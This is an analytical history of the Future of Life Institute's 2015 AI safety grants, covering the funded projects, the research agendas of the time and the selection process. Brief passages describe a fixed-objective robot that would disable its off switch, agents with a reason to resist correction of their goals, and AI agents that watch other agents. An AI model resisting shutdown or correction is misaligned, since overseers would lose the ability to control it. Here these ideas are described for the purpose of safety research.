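The programme page seems to omit three abstracts because of a clerical error. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also has separate pages for individual grants. The page for Aiken's *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems* has a field for the grant programme. The pages for Platzer's *Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems*, Roff's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, and Rossi's *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* lack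 that field. If the programme page collects its abstracts through the field, it would miss exactly these three. Roff's was the only project devoted to weapons, so a historian who used only the programme page would conclude that FLI had funded no such work.

### Learning what people want

Russell's project received $342,727, more than any other. It built on inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. The inverse problem is to watch someone's behavior and work out which reward function would explain it. Russell proposed to treat this as a cooperative game between a person and a machine. Both are trying to satisfy the person's objective, but the machine doesn't know at first what that objective is.

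Revathi Kumar's profile of the project, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (2016), which FLI published a year into the grant, reported two mathematical results. First, the person's best behavior in such a game can differ from doing the task as well as possible, which is how ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act. For example, someone showing a robot around a kitchen might do better to teach it than to just cook. Second, under reasonable assumptions, the machine can base its decisions on the probabilities it currently gives to the person's possible objectives, without remembering everything that led to them.

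The group then applied the idea to off switches. Suppose a robot thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is +2. If it announces the plan first, the owner allows the good plan and switches the robot off before the bad one, so the expected value is half of 10, or +5. Uncertainty about the objective gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Russell's group showed that a robot with a fixed objective, which has no such reason, would disable the switch. I chose these numbers as an illustration and assumed that the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one, which may be optimistic if the robot is much cleverer.

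The 2015 abstract contains none of this material about off switches. Its other main theme was that people and machines both have limited computing power. A machine that inferred people's wishes from their failures might conclude that they don't much mind cancer, because they haven't cured it. The machine also has to decide how long to think before it acts, a problem called metareasoning.

Evans, at Oxford, received $227,212 to work on a closely related problem. Algorithms that infer preferences from choices usually assume that people choose optimally given what they want. Such an algorithm would infer that someone who puts off a tax return until the last night prefers to do it then. The same behavior can come from a strange preference or from an ordinary preference and a mistake, so the algorithm needs some account of how people go wrong. Evans proposed algorithms that allow for procrastination,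 impulsiveness and false beliefs, and planned to compare their inferences with people's own judgments about what they preferred. Evans also planned to study whether this approach could ever capture all of human values.

Christiano asked for much less, $50,000, and took a different approach. If a person approves every decision, the system is slow and expensive. If nobody does, it may competently pursue the wrong goal. *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, his Future of Life Institute proposal, has the system do what a human operator would have decided if asked. Christiano noted that the system may predict the operator wrongly and that some decisions are too complicated for the operator to judge without help. Open Philanthropy grouped this project with Russell's and Evans's among several approaches to learning human values.

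Ouyang's project, on writing programs from examples, belongs here too. A program synthesizer takes a short description of what the user wants and finds a program that fits. Existing synthesizers were too literal. If a user asked for a word that starts with "a", a synthesizer might return just "a". Ouyang wanted to address this with linguists' models of how listeners work out what a speaker means.

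### Coping with unfamiliar conditions

Machine learning methods normally assume that a system will receive the same sort of data in use as in training. Liang, Ziebart and Dietterich all set out to relax that assumption.

Standard training chooses a model's settings, θ, to make the average error small on one distribution of data. Liang proposed to choose them for the worst distribution in a whole family of plausible ones, Q:

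`min over θ of [ max over q in Q of the average error of θ on q ]`

A self-driving car trained this way should cope with any weather that Q includes. It has no guarantee outside Q, so Liang added tests that run while the system is in use. If they detect that an assumption has failed, the system switches to a reasonable fallback. A third part of the project sought to learn the process behind the data rather than merely match the right outputs.

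Ziebart's idea was similar but focused on overconfidence. Ordinary methods often wrongly become more confident on cases unlike those they have seen. His approach sets the predictor against an imaginary adversary that chooses the worst possible answers still consistent with past observations. If the system has seen many similar cases, the adversary has few answers to choose from, and the predictor can be confident. On very different cases, the adversary can choose almost any answer, so the safest prediction is close to "I don't know".

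Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society, wanted systems to handle "unknown unknowns", things their designers never modelled. For classification, he planned to extend conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single one. If new examples resemble old ones, the set contains the right label at a rate the user chooses. Dietterich would add anomaly detection so that the method could also respond sensibly to inputs such as a new kind of object. Systems that act would first rule out unsafe outcomes, then maximize reward among those left. They would also monitor as many variables as possible, including ones that seem irrelevant to the task, because an unexpected side effect might show up in one of them.

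Li studied deep networks for recognizing objects in images. Researchers had recently found that such networks made far more errors when someone altered an image's pixels too slightly for a person to see. Li hoped to estimate how far a new image lay from the region where the trained network worked well, and to use that distance as a warning. A robot could then decline to act on an unreliable prediction. Open Philanthropy called deep learning "somewhat under-represented", which was, if anything, an understatement. Only Li's and Sotala's project summaries, of the 37, mention it, and the two projects together received $141,642, about 2% of the money.

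### Proofs, and doubts about proofs

Aiken's team at Stanford based their proposal on the problem that AI software often keeps working, more or less, when it contains a bug. A learning program with a mistake in its mathematics may just learn a little worse, without anyone noticing. The team proposed to write several standard algorithms for probabilistic inference, which update beliefs in the light of evidence, along with formal proofs that the code is correct. What counts as correct differs between algorithms, since one should compute an exact answer, while another draws random samples that should follow the correct distribution in the long run. The team therefore also planned to build a library of formal mathematics.

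Ermon also worked on inference, but more on its accuracy than its code. Exact methods are impractically slow on large problems, and faster approximate methods usually give no limit on how wrong their answers might be. Ermon wanted fast methods that came with a certificate of accuracy. Two papers among the programme's results concern one such method, which estimates how many solutions a problem has by adding random constraints. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions. If solutions survive ten constraints but usually not eleven, there were probably around 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, to begin with.

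Platzer's project dealt with machines that combine computer decisions with physical motion, such as aircraft and cars. He already had a tool for proving them safe, called KeYmaera, and had put considerable effort into using it on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The grant was meant to make such proofs quicker for systems that include AI. Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, reported that the first year was spent mostly on the tool, including ways to replace part of a formula with an equivalent part without redoing the whole proof. The plan for the second year was to model AI-based systems. Starting with the tool was sensible, since the ACAS X proof had shown where it was slow, though a sceptic could call the project an existing research programme with a new sponsor.

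Ramana Kumar, a Cambridge researcher, received $36,750 to study a problem in which an AI system has to prove things about its own successor. A system that plans to replace itself with a more capable version can't predict everything the new version will do. It would instead try to argue in general terms that the new version's actions will be safe, because the new version acts only when it has proved an action safe, and whatever it proves is true.

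A proof system runs into trouble when it has to prove that whatever it proves is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. This matters because an inconsistent system could "prove" any action safe. Löb's theorem, a related result, creates a bigger problem. It implies that the system can prove "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe" only for actions it can already prove safe, which is little help when the successor is meant to think of new ones. Logicians had partial solutions on paper. Kumar proposed to build toy agents that used them, partly because existing proof software handled self-reference badly.

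Fallenstein's $250,000 went to MIRI for a broader set of problems, and the project shared its title with the 2014 agenda Fallenstein had written with Soares. One problem was how to build a corrigible agent, one that doesn't resist correction. An agent ordinarily has a reason to stop its programmers from changing its goal, because the change would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. Another was "ontology identification", or how to connect a goal stated in everyday terms to the machine's model of the world. If the goal is to keep humans healthy and the model consists of particles, there has to be a way to identify the humans among the particles. The team also proposed work on agents that are part of the world they reason about, and on cooperation between agents.

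Steunebrink, at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, thought it was a mistake to seek formal proofs about self-improving machines. Such proofs depend on unrealistic assumptions and run into Löb's theorem, and in the words of the project summary, they end up "not proving much at all". Steunebrink proposed a machine that makes small, reversible changes to itself, tests each one against experience, and keeps those that work. People would watch how well it kept to its constraints while it was still growing, and put it under pressure to see whether it broke them. FLI gave this project $196,650. Good behavior during a test may not last once the machine is more capable, and this kind of case is what made people want proofs.

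### Explanations and machine ethics

Veloso's project was about robots that can explain their actions. Her group at Carnegie Mellon had service robots that moved around buildings, and it planned to use their logs of sensor readings and decisions to answer questions. A person could ask why a robot had chosen one action over another, and correct the robot if the reason was bad. The first papers were on "verbalization", in which a robot narrates its experience. Explaining what goes on inside a neural network is a different task, because there may be no readable record of reasons to translate.

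Three teams tried to put ethics into the machine more directly. Rossi received $275,000 to study groups of people and machines that make decisions together. Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi*, writes that basic ethical "laws" would be constraints on what the system may do, and the system would keep the risk of breaking them below a fixed limit. Less absolute principles would have priorities that could change with the context. Rossi also planned to use CP-nets, a way to write down preferences that depend on circumstances, such as wanting white wine if the meal is fish. Her voting method would combine everyone's preferences, as ordinary methods do, but would also check the result against the ethical principles so that a majority couldn't override them.

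Conitzer, at Duke, was less sure what the rules should be. Most AI systems judged actions by their consequences, while people also care about rights, promises, family roles and intentions. The project would collect such features from moral philosophy and surveys, use machine learning to find which ones affect people's judgments, and weigh them using social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. Conitzer hoped the resulting system might help people notice their own biases. But a system trained on human judgments will also learn those biases unless someone decides which judgments are mistaken.

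Weld's project was closer to engineering. Planning programs search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, without accounting for harmful side effects. Weld wanted to give them social norms that they would not knowingly violate. The qualifier "knowingly" is important because a robot can follow a norm against breaking things only if it can recognize that something will break.

### Law, weapons and work

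Asaro's $116,974 project on liability was mainly conceptual. He planned to distinguish causing harm from being legally or morally responsible for it, survey existing law, and produce a book with recommendations for policymakers.

Heather Roff received $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons required. Many governments said that such weapons must remain under it, but diplomats had adopted the phrase without defining it. Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Heather Roff*, describes a database of 284 weapons systems made by leading manufacturers in Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. Roff coded each system on about 20 capabilities and grouped these into three indices: moving by itself, finding targets, and setting goals or making plans. Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, but few if any could do much goal-setting or planning.

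That finding makes the debate less hypothetical, because many of the abilities that worried people were already in service. Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, the organisation that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", then listed elements of such control, including predictable technology and enough time for a person to intervene. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* summarizes a later paper in which Roff argued that the laws of war themselves imply serious limits on such weapons, if those laws require humans to judge whether an attack is proportionate.

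Webb asked how to tax an economy as it automates. Taxes discourage the effort that progress depends on, but automation may leave more people without work, and supporting them requires higher taxes. As a rough illustration, if every unemployed person receives half the average wage, funded by a tax on wages, the tax rate is about 6% when a tenth of people are unemployed and 50% when half are. Webb proposed to find the path of taxes and subsidies that would do the most good over the whole transition. FLI gave this project $76,318. It also gave $125,000 to Wooldridge's project on a code of ethics for AI researchers, which would borrow from medicine.

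### Forecasting and strategy

Several grants funded more careful thinking about when human-level AI might arrive. Grace's project, AI Impacts, was estimating the brain's computing performance in traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer can follow links in a network, to compare it with supercomputers. It was also collecting cases in which a technology had suddenly jumped ahead, to judge whether AI might do the same. Grace wrote that the FLI money, together with $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

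Baum planned to use fault trees to break the development of superintelligence into steps and estimate the probability of each. Engineers use fault trees to trace which failures, alone or in combination, could cause a disaster. The method at least requires people to state their assumptions, though the numbers they put into it would mostly be guesses.

Cotton-Barratt proposed a model of which safety work to fund first. If human-level AI is coming soon, direct work on safety is best, because nobody will have time to do it later. If it is far off, developing theory and training researchers is more valuable, and future researchers can deal with the details. The model would weight these possibilities by their probability, allow for diminishing returns, and include an estimate of how "near-sighted" people are, based on past attempts to plan for coming problems.

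Bostrom's joint Oxford-Cambridge centre was meant to turn this kind of thinking into policy. The proposal argued that policy on nuclear fission had come after the technology, and that safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to implement. It named both the technology and irresponsible governments as dangers. The grant made up most of FLI's policy spending.

### How the money compared with the plan

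Whether FLI kept to the rough split it had announced depends a good deal on how one classifies machine ethics. The people working on it were largely computer scientists who wanted to write algorithms, but the RFP listed the subject under law and ethics. Wellman's study of financial markets is also hard to classify. Forecasting counts as policy in both versions below because FLI asked for the two together in the RFP.

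| Area | FLI's expectation | Machine ethics and finance under computer science | Machine ethics and finance under law, ethics and economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 60% | 47% |
| Policy | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 7% | 20% |
| Education | 15% | 7% | 7% |

The same list of grants could be used to report that FLI spent half of what it expected on law, ethics and economics, or a third more than it expected, so one can't conclude much from that share or from the share for computer science. Policy received more than planned, mostly because of one large award.

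The shortfall in education is larger than the 7% figure suggests, because only two of the four grants, worth 3% of the money, were mainly for teaching students. They funded Salamon's workshop on reasoning for 45 young AI researchers and Steinhardt's summer programme for gifted high school pupils. Wallach's grant, the largest of the four at $180,000, paid for workshops where experts from different fields would meet, and Vardi's paid for a one-day summit in Washington on the future of work. FLI had said that the split would depend on the number and quality of applications, so it may have received few good proposals for education.

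## Whether funded projects reveal problems the agendas left out

Many of the 37 projects have an obvious counterpart in a research agenda. But someone who had read only the two agendas that existed in early 2015 would not have predicted a study of stock-market panics, or one of AI systems that police each other. Projects like these are the best evidence for the hopeful reading of the grants, which rests on a short argument:

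1. If a project on some problem won a grant, the people who proposed it and the people who reviewed it had considered that problem.
2. Some of the projects are about problems that no agenda of the time included.
3. So the grants reveal problems that people had considered and the agendas omitted.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is modest, since a single good example would establish it. But both premises are open to doubt, and the second is easier to check.

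### Five candidates

The five projects that look hardest to match with the agendas are those of Herd, Wellman, Parkes, Weller and Sotala. The Future of Life Institute published a summary of each project. The comparison uses the agendas by Soares and Fallenstein and by Russell and colleagues. The coding rule requires stating each problem both narrowly and broadly.

Herd received $98,400 to study AI that works the way the brain does, with some innate motivations and some learned goals. Herd planned to run an existing neural network model of human decision-making in a very simple environment to see how its behavior changed as it learned. The system's motivations might move away from the ones it started with ("motivational drift"), or its concepts might change during training ("representational drift"). Representational drift could be just as dangerous, because a goal of protecting people depends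 on what the system counts as a person.

Soares and Fallenstein had already raised the problem of representational drift. They ask how to locate the things a goal refers to inside a machine's model of the world, and note that the machine needs some way to cope when the model changes. Their example is a goal about atoms in a machine whose model has changed to one based on quantum physics. That change is more abrupt than the drift Herd had in mind, but it creates the same problem.

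Motivational drift is harder to find in the agendas. Soares and Fallenstein worry about something close to the opposite, an agent that protects its preferences from its own programmers. When they discuss agents that change, the agent decides to rewrite itself or build a successor, and the question is whether it reasons well about the result. Russell and colleagues also recommend research on verifying systems that modify themselves. In Herd's system, motivations could shift as a by-product of learning, without the system deciding to change. Both agendas include the broad problem of a system that becomes unsafe while it changes, but neither includes this narrower one.

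*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* comes closer. Its section on keeping an AI system's goals stable includes a question about whether people keep their values as their abilities grow through childhood and adolescence. But FLI's website gives the survey's first publication date as 25 January 2016, almost seven months after the awards. The text addresses potential grantees, and the RFP links to a longer list of questions, so applicants probably saw some version of it in 2015. It is unclear whether that version included the question about childhood.

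Wellman's project started from the 2008 financial crisis. Trading programs already dominated the markets for many assets and acted far faster than people could react. Wellman wanted to know when they would make prices unstable. The team planned to simulate markets full of these programs, with each one's strategy chosen based on the others', and to search for weaknesses that a trader could exploit. It would also model who owed money to whom, to see how an abnormal price in one market could set off a panic in the wider financial system.

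The closest item in either agenda is the one on market disruptions by Russell and colleagues. "Disruptions" could mean crashes or just industries having to change. The survey's longer version of the item appears next to questions about which industries are easiest to automate and how many years ahead anyone could predict this, which strongly suggests the second meaning. Russell and colleagues also mention autonomous trading systems once, in a list with vehicles and weapons, as a reason for wanting more reliable software, but they don't describe programs that together destabilize a market.

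Parkes worked on mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people produce good results. A standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth $100 to a bidder and the best rival bid is $80, the bidder pays $80 whether they bid $100 or $85, so they gain nothing by bidding less than the painting is worth to them. Parkes expected huge numbers of AI systems belonging to different firms, individuals and governments, and wanted rules that would make harmful behavior unprofitable for them.

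Both agendas discuss AI systems that deal with other agents. Russell and colleagues recommend research on how networked systems should decide what to trust, and on how a system should account for correlations between its behavior and that of others. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a program that plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. These problems concern how one system should reason, and neither agenda raises Parkes's question of what rules to set for a population of systems.

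Weller's exploratory one-year project would look at the strengths and weaknesses of using some AI agents to watch others and report bad behavior, and at whether the watchers should be allowed to step in. This remedy was new, but Russell and colleagues had already wanted ways to contain systems that might misbehave, and had suggested anomaly detection as part of the answer.

Of the five projects, Sotala's is the easiest to match to the agendas. Sotala proposed to use deep learning to teach machines the concepts in which people express moral values, and to study how people acquire those concepts. Russell and colleagues recommend research on how learned versions of human concepts carry over to new situations, and suggest value-learning methods modelled on the way people acquire ethical values.

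| Project | What goes wrong, stated narrowly | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herd | Learning shifts a system's motivations without anyone intending it | Absent | Listed |
| Herd | A system's concepts change, and the meaning of its goals changes with them | Listed | Listed |
| Wellman | Trading programs make prices unstable, and the damage spreads | Absent | Listed |
| Parkes | AI systems with different owners each pursue their own interests, and the overall result is bad | Absent | Listed |
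| Weller | AI agents misbehave and nobody catches them in time | Listed | Listed |
| Sotala | A machine's concepts differ from people's, so it misunderstands their values | Listed | Listed |

By the rule, three of the five projects contain a special case that neither agenda describes, and the other two address problems already listed. None of the problems is new in its broad form. The second premise is true only for problems stated in some detail.

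### Old work under new names

The first premise looks safer, since it is hard to write a proposal about a problem without considering it. But researchers can give old work a new name in a proposal, and Open Philanthropy had become more worried about this by the time of its review, a year and a half into the projects. It wanted to see researchers trying to find or solve open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable. It mostly didn't name projects, to avoid harming anyone's reputation unfairly.

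Some funded projects may have continued work the applicants were already doing. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many three-year projects averaged only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. A grant of that size is more likely to top up existing work than to start a new project, though this is an inference from the figures, and Open Philanthropy said only that it would look into the low costs. FLI also expected some continuity, because full proposals had to explain how the project fitted into the applicant's present research.

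But work that would have happened anyway is not always relabelled work. Open Philanthropy thought eight of the grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects without FLI's money. If they would have worked on AI safety unpaid, that is better evidence that they cared about the problem than a proposal is. In the same rough sorting, Daniel Dewey picked out four projects as especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more as promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgments.

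By the time of that review, FLI was reporting 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme, a respectable number for projects halfway through. The papers show that the money paid for research, but they are weak evidence against the charge that teams relabelled existing work. A team continuing its earlier work would also publish, and probably sooner than a team starting on something unfamiliar.

The total of 43 is also slightly too high. The list on the Future of Life Institute's programme page includes a technical report on self-improving machines from 2013, two years before the grants. The institute's annual report for 2016 gives the same total but lists only 42 entries, leaving out the 2013 report. Some of the other entries are working papers or technical reports, which don't normally go through peer review.

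The annual report credits almost every paper to a grant, but only 18 of the 37 grants have any papers. Fallenstein's has six, and Ermon's and Rossi's have four each. Of the five candidates above, Parkes has two papers, Wellman has one, and Herd, Weller and Sotala have none. These three may still have done the work, since papers take time and some projects had more than a year left. But so far the only evidence that anyone pursued motivational drift is a proposal.

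### What the teams proposed and what they published

Individual papers are better evidence about relabelling than the total is. Russell proposed developing a cooperative, game-theoretic version of inverse reinforcement learning. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which closely matches his proposal.

Another paper from the same grant is harder to connect with safety. Aijun Bai and Russell worked on a way for a program to treat very similar situations as one when it plans ahead. The Future of Life Institute described this as an optimization that gives artificial agents more foresight. That sounds like making AI more capable, which the RFP ruled out funding for its own sake. The paper arguably fits the grant, because better planning is somewhat relevant to the proposal's other theme, limited computing power. Still,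 a reader who saw only this paper would not guess that it came from a safety programme. Even a project that clearly did what it promised can include ordinary AI research, so sorting whole projects into real safety work and relabelled AI research is too crude.

The best-known paper credited to the grant to Fallenstein at MIRI is usually called *Logical Induction*. In it, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues set out an algorithm for judging how likely a logical statement is to be true before anyone has proved or disproved it. The paper is not directly about any of the topics the grant proposal named, such as corrigibility or agents that are part of the world they reason about.

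Soares and Fallenstein had illustrated the underlying problem with a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory allows for uncertainty about which machine is in the box. But it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows which chute the ball will drop into, and a real reasoner may know every part of the machine and still have to guess.

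This problem, logical uncertainty, was one of the six topics in the 2014 agenda. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a July announcement of its second agenda, reported "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty" and counted it as progress on the first agenda. Two more of the six papers credited to the grant laid groundwork for logical induction. The work was related to the proposal, because an agent that is part of its world can't compute everything about that world and has to guess in this way. But the proposal doesn't name the topic, so a historian would learn from the agenda, but not from the grant, that it worried MIRI in 2015.

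The two early papers credited to Parkes's grant cover half of his plan, which was to study "bandit" problems with many agents and private data. These problems are named after a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best while losing as little as possible. One paper is on bandit algorithms with differential privacy, a guarantee that the results reveal almost nothing about any one person's data. The other applies the same guarantee to a common method of updating beliefs. Judging by their titles and FLI's descriptions, neither deals with incentives between AI systems, the part of the proposal that the agendas lacked. Russell and colleagues had already listed privacy.

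Wellman's one listed paper, with Uday Rajan, is about how trading programs could cheat markets and where new rules might help. It covers less than the proposal did. But the pair had already given a talk on AI threats to the financial system on 4 June 2015, almost four weeks before FLI announced the winners, so they evidently took the subject seriously before they knew whether they would be funded.

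None of this refutes the first premise, which is about what people had considered, because they had to consider a problem to describe it. Parkes had thought about incentives between AI systems even if all the early papers were on privacy. Relabelling would matter more if a proposal were too vague to describe a particular problem, or if an outsider had borrowed AI safety vocabulary without much idea of what it meant, but Herd, Wellman and Parkes were all quite specific.

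A funded project is weaker evidence that the reviewers had considered a problem than that the applicants had. FLI asked reviewers to consider how important success would be, but also the applicants' qualifications, the feasibility of the work, its cost and what the grant might do for someone's career. A reviewer could therefore approve a project because the researcher was excellent, without thinking much about the problem. It is safer to claim only that the applicants had considered it.

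### Broad headings and narrow questions

An agenda covers a field in a few pages, while a proposal describes to a panel what one team will do with three years and a modest budget, so the proposals naturally contain details that the agendas don't. If any such detail makes a project new, then every project is new, including Aiken's plan to prove particular inference algorithms correct. But nothing in AI safety can ever be new if the "validity" heading of Russell and colleagues includes every kind of unwanted behavior it could conceivably apply to. Under either standard, the answer depends little on the grants themselves.

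This is a serious objection, and the coding rule only partly answers it. Writing a narrow and a broad sentence for each problem shows how much depends on the wording, but not which sentence to prefer. A better test is whether the project's problem would remain if researchers completely solved the problem on the agenda. Aiken's would not, because anyone who could verify AI systems in general could verify an inference algorithm.

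Wellman's problem would remain even if verification, validity, security and control were all in perfect order for each trading program. If ten funds each run a program that sells once a share's price has fallen by 3%, and each sale lowers the price by roughly another 1%, then a 3% fall one morning will make all ten programs sell and the fall will grow to about 13%. The market would crash even though every program met its specification and did what its owner wanted, no hacker was involved, and a person could have switched any of them off.

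Much the same is true of Parkes's problem. Soares and Fallenstein wanted better decision theory partly so that a program facing its own copy would see that the two are bound to act alike, and cooperate. That reasoning wouldn't help two different programs whose owners are competing for the same money. For those programs, someone has to design rules that reward good behavior.

Motivational drift is a weaker example of a problem the agendas left out. Russell and colleagues say that much remains to be done before anyone can be confident that a learning system will learn to meet its design criteria. If researchers could guarantee that throughout a system's life, they would have dealt with drift too. Herd chose well in singling out this way for learning to go wrong, but it is part of a problem already on the list.

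A weaker version of the argument still holds. Wellman and Parkes both worked on harm that comes from many AI systems interacting, even when each does what its owner wants, and neither agenda set this out as a problem. This gap is more interesting than a missing example under an existing heading. The agenda writers may still have known about the problem, since Russell and colleagues thank Parkes, an expert on mechanism design, for feedback on their document.

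It also doesn't follow that the grants regularly went beyond the agendas. These five projects were the most promising candidates, and most of them already had a place on a list. The result also depends on leaving out the *survey*, which suggests using mechanism design to control some kinds of AI and discusses what would happen if several projects approached superintelligence at once. Someone who counted it as an agenda could reasonably say that it covered Parkes's problem as well as Herd's, though Wellman's market panics would still be missing.

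## How the 2015 competition decided what entered the record

Wellman's proposal on market panics and Parkes's on clashing incentives are on record because both won. About seven in eight applicants lost, and their proposals are private. The way FLI chose the winners affects how much we can learn from them about opinion in the field, and some of its rules had little to do with which problems mattered.

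### From 300 applications to 37

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued the call for proposals on 22 January 2015, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015), and applicants had less than six weeks to submit a first proposal. At the end of March, Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that FLI had invited "roughly the strongest quarter" of the 300 or so applicants to continue.

| Stage | Proposals | What reviewers had for a project grant |
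|---|---|---|
| First round, due 1 March | About 300 | A summary of 300–500 words, a short draft budget and a CV |
| Second round, due 17 May | About 75 invited | Up to 15 pages, a detailed budget and CVs for senior staff |
| Awards, 1 July | 37 | |

In the first round, reviewers rejected roughly 225 proposals based on about a page of text each. About half of those invited to the second round won. Most rejections therefore came when reviewers had the least information. An applicant with an unfamiliar problem had at most 500 words to explain it and to argue that it was on topic and likely to have an impact.

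The first-round reviewers were experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, according to the *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 16 grant reviewers. FLI has not published how many people read each application.

### What the rules favoured

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has two versions of the request for proposals on its website, and only one contains the promise that projects on unlisted topics could qualify. The other, on the programme page, also refers applicants to projects from "prior Large Grant programs", although this was FLI's first competition. It looks like an earlier draft adapted from another funder's call. If FLI circulated it in January 2015, some applicants may have taken the list of sample topics more literally than FLI intended. Open Philanthropy heard from applicants who weren't sure what kinds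 of research were eligible.

The priorities document that FLI issued with the call also influenced how people described their work. Fallenstein's abstract opens by citing it. Ouyang's abstract, on writing programs from examples, begins by naming "valid behavior" as a goal of AI, and validity is one of the document's four headings for computer science. Ouyang could just as well have used another term for the problem, which is that programs interpret requests too literally. The wording of an abstract is therefore poor evidence of how a team thought about its problem before reading the call.

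FLI excluded work that only made AI more capable and gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to far exceed its current abilities. This priority reflected an opinion about which problems mattered, and it favoured applicants who could connect their work to advanced AI in a few hundred words. That is easier for a project on machines that rewrite themselves than for one on bugs in today's software.

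Another rule worked against problems that were already popular. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to complement conventional funding, so it told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally not be a good candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation, the US military research agency DARPA, or corporate research budgets. MIRI had left verification out of its agenda for much the same reason. FLI can't have applied the rule very strictly, because it funded verification projects. Open Philanthropy also thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere.

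Applicants could submit several ideas in the first round, but FLI would invite at most one full proposal from each principal investigator (the researcher leading a project) or "closely associated group". This spread the money over more people, but it also left the portfolio with only one idea per winner, probably the most fundable one. FLI seems to have applied the group limit loosely. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a fuller copy of Open Philanthropy's writeup, mentions two proposals on behalf of MIRI, and two projects based there, Fallenstein's and Grace's, won grants.

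FLI also capped overhead, the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration, at 15%. If a project has $200,000 of direct costs and the university normally adds 50%, a conventional funder would pay $300,000 and FLI would pay $230,000. The researcher has the same amount to spend either way, but the university gets $70,000 less and may object. Some applicants didn't know whether or when to negotiate this with their institutions. The cap was probably easier for independent researchers, who could apply through a non-profit that administers grants. Baum, Ouyang and Sotala received their grants through non-profits that were not universities.

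Musk's donation came with the condition that FLI pay it out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If FLI had given $500,000 of the first year's money to one-year projects, it would have had $1.5 million a year for three-year projects, and $500,000 would have gone unspent in each of the second and third years. In effect, each dollar for a one-year project used up three dollars of the budget. Open Philanthropy's grant eased the problem, and its programme officer, Howie Lempel, helped restructure budgets so that some shorter projects could receive their money over a longer period. Open Philanthropy later estimated that about ten projects would have lost some value without his work on their budgets.

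Between the rounds, FLI pressed applicants to ask for less. In an email quoted by GiveWell, it predicted a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and another significant rise at $100,000. It also wrote: "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget." The RFP had advertised project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. Only three of the 32 project grants were above $250,000, and 11 were for $100,000 or less, four of them between $98,000 and $100,000. Seven more were for exactly $200,000. Seven different projects are unlikely to have cost exactly the same, so either the applicants or the panel, which could adjust budgets, probably trimmed them to that amount.

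The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also warned against "fishing for money", meaning recasting an existing research programme to suit the call. It said it would not fund such proposals, or renew them if it had funded them by mistake. Open Philanthropy later worried about this same problem, which suggests that the warning didn't fully work. A committee reviewed multi-year grants annually, and FLI expected it to end some and reduce others. Selection therefore continued after July 2015 and could affect which projects lasted long enough to publish.

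### The proposals that withdrew

Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because full proposals were long, there wasn't much money on offer, and FLI wanted smaller budgets. Those applicants stayed in. Open Philanthropy never had the chance to ask the ones who did withdraw why, so its suggestion that budget pressure helped explain the shortage of deep learning projects is an informed guess.

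Two of the rules also support this. FLI could not pay for the capital-intensive computing that the largest neural networks needed. It also preferred work that others wouldn't fund, which would have counted against deep learning because technology companies were already investing heavily in it. But Li's project on image recognition cost only $121,642, so a team could do useful safety research on deep networks with a modest grant. The number of deep learning proposals among the original 300 would help settle the matter, but it isn't public.

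### What depended on a few people

Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and was later first author of *Concrete Problems*, joined the review panel. In the first round he argued for 11 proposals, and 10 of them advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that these 10 would not have advanced without him. Four of them won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected in the second round or withdrawn before then.

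If that impression is right, about one winner in nine got through because one adviser, Amodei, argued for it. The ten proposals he rescued from below the first-round cut did nearly as well in the second round as the rest: four of the ten succeeded, compared with 33 of about 65. This suggests that the first-round cut did not reliably separate strong proposals from weak ones. But Amodei may have picked the best of those below the cut, and he also sat on the panel that made the final decisions.

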